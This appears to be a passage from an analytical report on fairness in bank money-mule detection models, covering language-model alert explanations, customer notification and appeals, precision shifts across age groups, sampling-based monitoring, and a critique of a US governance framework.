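For each alert, TreeSHAP identifies the ten features that most influenced the score. A language model on the bank's own hardware receives each feature's value and contribution, along with typical values for comparison, and writes a short list of red flags. The mule model uses age and country but not gender or ethnicity. Age has the most influence overall, so it will often be among the ten, and the analyst may then see a customer's age as a reason for suspicion.

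One published example lists "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" as a warning sign. This could mean a long relationship with the bank or, because the model records age as days since birth, a 32-year-old person. The instructions are also limited to suspicious patterns, and the required format has no place for an innocent explanation.

Zhang and colleagues compared three language models on 20 alerts, using evaluators who didn't know which model had written each text. The model they chose scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy but 2.9 for completeness. The models' most common mistakes were exaggerating Shapley values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misreading ratios of incoming to outgoing payments. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the test couldn't measure how misleading the text would be about an innocent customer.

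| Safeguard | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| Excluding gender and ethnicity | Described, with no test for proxies or error rates by group |
| Regular review of age and country features | Described, with no results |
| Language model may cite only the ten features | Partly tested on the 20 alerts; no new test after the bank tightened the instructions |
| Experts check texts for errors and discriminatory wording | Described, with no results |
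| Analysts make the final decision | Share of confirmed alerts measured, but not the influence of the score or text |

### What to show the analyst

OCBC's language model sees ten numbers and categories rather than the customer's full payment record. This keeps the names in that record out of the model's input, a benefit Zhang and colleagues don't discuss. *MortarBench* (2026) tested language models that read bank statements for mortgage lenders, inserting deposits that differed only in the sender's name. When asked which deposits could be of foreign origin, the models picked those with non-English personal names more often than those with English ones, by an average of 58 percentage points. A bank that lets a language model summarise raw payments could reproduce the Dutch problem with foreign names in the analyst's briefing.

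Analysts often need to know a customer's occupation to judge an alert, because they can't tell whether €4,000 in cash is unusual without knowing whether the customer runs a market stall. They rarely need the customer's age to judge a payment pattern. A team reviewing suspected money mules could therefore hide age, name and nationality at first, ask the analyst for a provisional decision, and then reveal them. If analysts often change their minds after seeing a customer's age, they should have to write down why. When the bank is looking for scam victims, the analyst may need the age from the start to decide whom to call first.

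Comparing customers with their own past also makes group membership less important. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes a system in which each alert shows how far the account has moved from its behaviour over the previous 30 days. The shop assistant can explain an alert for "nine new senders this week, none in the last month", but not one for "high risk for her age".

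A bank should test such changes by their effect on decisions, because analysts may like a format that doesn't help them. The retailer's analysts, for example, felt more confident with explanations that didn't improve their work. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals gave higher ratings to explanations that traced the path of the money than to lists of features, but those ratings don't measure whether the explanations improved decisions.

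### What the bank can tell the customer

If the bank freezes the shop assistant's account and files a suspicious activity report, American law forbids it to reveal that the report exists. European and British law contain similar bans. But the American ban doesn't make the underlying payments secret, so the bank can generally tell her that it has restricted her account, list the transfers it wants her to explain, say which documents would help, and give a deadline and a way to complain. It should not tell other customers that they haven't been reported, because anyone who wasn't told this could then infer that they had been. It is safest to send everyone the same letter at the same stage, whether or not they have been reported.

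In Britain, a bank waiting for the authorities' consent to release money may have to tell the customer less, but it can usually still explain how to complain.

Explaining the model's part in a decision is harder. Where customers have a right to an explanation of an automated decision, a truthful one must mention age if age was a main reason. Drafting that explanation before launch is a useful way to check whether customers would accept it. For example, "We refused your application partly because criminals often steal the identities of people your age" is unlikely to satisfy an honest 67-year-old.

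Someone other than the first analyst should decide an appeal, and should look at the customer's evidence before looking at the score. If the appeal succeeds, the bank should unfreeze the account, correct the label, delete any entry in its internal register, and stop counting the mistaken report in the scores of the customer's friends and relatives.

Customers can also complain to an outside body, such as Kifid in the Netherlands or the Financial Ombudsman Service in Britain. In the United States, a bank that refuses an account because of a consumer reporting agency's file must name the agency, and the applicant can dispute errors in the file.

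Successful appeals can show a bank where its errors are, but not how many it makes, because few of the people affected complain.

### When fraud moves to another age group

A model can become unfair without anyone changing it. Suppose a bank has 10,000 younger and 10,000 older customers and uses a model that includes age to detect money mules. The model catches 60% of younger mules and wrongly flags 4% of innocent younger customers. For older customers, the rates are 40% and 0.7%. Last year, 200 mules were younger and 50 were older. This year, recruiters turn to older people, and 50 mules are younger and 200 are older.

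| | Mules | Mules caught | Innocent customers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year, younger | 200 | 120 | 392 | 23% |
| Last year, older | 50 | 20 | 70 | 22% |
| This year, younger | 50 | 30 | 398 | 7% |
| This year, older | 200 | 80 | 69 | 54% |

The bank can no longer argue, as it could last year, that its alerts are equally reliable for both groups and that younger customers face more alerts because more of them are mules. Innocent younger customers are still nearly six times as likely to be flagged as innocent older ones, now on much weaker evidence, and the model misses 120 older mules.

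The false positive rates are still 4% and 0.7%, so a bank that watched only those would miss the change. Overall precision falls only from 23% to 19%, which the bank could mistake for an ordinary bad year. Precision by age group shows the change immediately, and the bank can calculate it from its reviewed alerts.

Real shifts are more complicated because honest customers change their behaviour too, and fraudsters learn how to fool the model in use, as *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* points out.

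### A monitoring routine

A bank learns little about the mules a model misses by reviewing only its alerts. In OCBC's tests, each score band below the threshold contained at most eight labelled cases. To learn more about missed mules, a bank has to review a random sample of unflagged customers.

A bank can estimate how many money mules its model missed with fewer reviews if it samples more heavily where mules are more likely. Suppose the model leaves 100,000 customers in one age group unflagged, and 2,000 of them score just below the threshold. The bank reviews one in 20 of those 2,000 and one in 200 of the rest, or 590 people in total. It finds six mules in the first sample and one in the second. Each of the six counts as 20 missed mules and the other one as 200, so the estimate is 6 × 20 + 200 = 320. If the model caught 300 mules in this age group, its true positive rate for the group is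 about 300 / 620, or 48%.

Without that last mule, the estimate would have been 71%. One quarter's sample is therefore too small to compare groups, so the bank should pool several quarters. OCBC's team would need about six weeks for 590 reviews at its usual pace. Mixing these customers into the normal queue and hiding all scores would also show how analysts decide without a score's influence.

The following schedule is a reasonable starting point:

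| When | What to check | What should prompt action |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | False positive rate and precision by age band, sex and broad occupation group, before and after review | A gap above the bank's limit, and larger than chance, two months in a row |
| Quarterly | Random reviews, pooled over the past year, and successful appeals by group | A difference in true positive rates larger than chance |
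| Yearly and before any retraining | The model with and without each sensitive feature, on the latest months | A gain in detection that chance could explain |
| After a new scam, product or rule | The monthly figures, ahead of schedule | Any sharp change in one group's precision |

The bank should retrain the model when fraud patterns have changed, as in the age example. If the gap arises in review, a retrained model would learn from the analysts' unequal decisions. The bank should instead change what analysts see or how they decide, and re-review the affected cases before using them for training. While it investigates, it can stop automatic restrictions for the affected group and require a second analyst to approve any restriction.

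Each sensitive feature needs a written reason with an expiry date. For age in a model that detects money mules, the entry might record that removing age made the model miss another 50 of the 670 mules in the June test, give or take 20. It might also record that age may affect the order of review but can't justify freezing an account, and that permission to use age ends next June unless a new test supports it. Writing only that age is predictive is not enough, because that would also be true of a model that had learned from unequal checks.

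One named manager should sign these entries and have the power to pause the model. That manager should be accountable for both fairness and the amount of crime caught, because a fraud team judged only on the crime it catches has little reason to accept a fairer model that catches slightly less. The manager should also issue written rules on when analysts may override a score, which the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for.

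### A published framework for American banks

*A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (Uddin, 2026) includes some of this routine in a framework for development, validation and monitoring. Every month, the bank scores its model green, amber or red on each of performance, stability over time, fairness and the documentation of suspicious activity reports. The overall score is the worst of the four, so excellent detection can't offset a failure on fairness. A red score goes to the chief risk officer.

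Uddin also makes a good case for testing models on data from after the training period. On a public set of 590,540 online payments, a neural network that reads transactions in sequence had an AUC of 0.92 in an ordinary test, but only 0.86 when trained on the earliest three-quarters of the payments and tested on the rest. A boosted-tree model stayed at 0.90.

The fairness test is the weakest part. It estimates customers' race from postal codes and checks whether the ten most important features have similar Shapley values across groups. It leaves out age and gender, and it doesn't compare error rates. If two groups had identical Shapley values and were flagged equally often, but one contained half as much fraud, that group's alerts would be half as precise. A model also passes if the differences between groups aren't statistically significant, which is more likely when a bank has little data.

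The framework would probably miss the shift in the age example. It checks for changes in the ranking of features by Shapley value, but those values depend on the model and its inputs, not on which customers turn out to be mules, so with the same model and almost the same customers, the ranking would barely change. The other trigger, an AUC below 0.85 for two months, is calculated across all customers, so a decline in one age group might not set it off.

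The evidence that banks could use the framework comes from a fictional community bank. Its model flags 1,847 payments, of which 1,204 are fraudulent. Uddin calls the resulting 65% recall, but it is precision. Uddin also reports that one of the bank's models passes a minimum AUC of 0.90, although its AUC is 0.897. Elsewhere, Uddin reports the best ratio of benefits to costs for a combined model that catches 2,575 frauds with 2,483 false alarms, although the boosted trees catch more frauds (3,360) with fewer false alarms (1,021).

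The legal mapping needs checking too. It relies on a 2022 federal position on disparate impact that the July 2026 rule has superseded, and on model-risk guidance from 2011. It also describes fraud detection as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, although the Act exempts it from that category. A bank could still adopt the monthly schedule, the test on later data and the lowest-score rule, but it should replace the fairness score with error rates and precision for each group.
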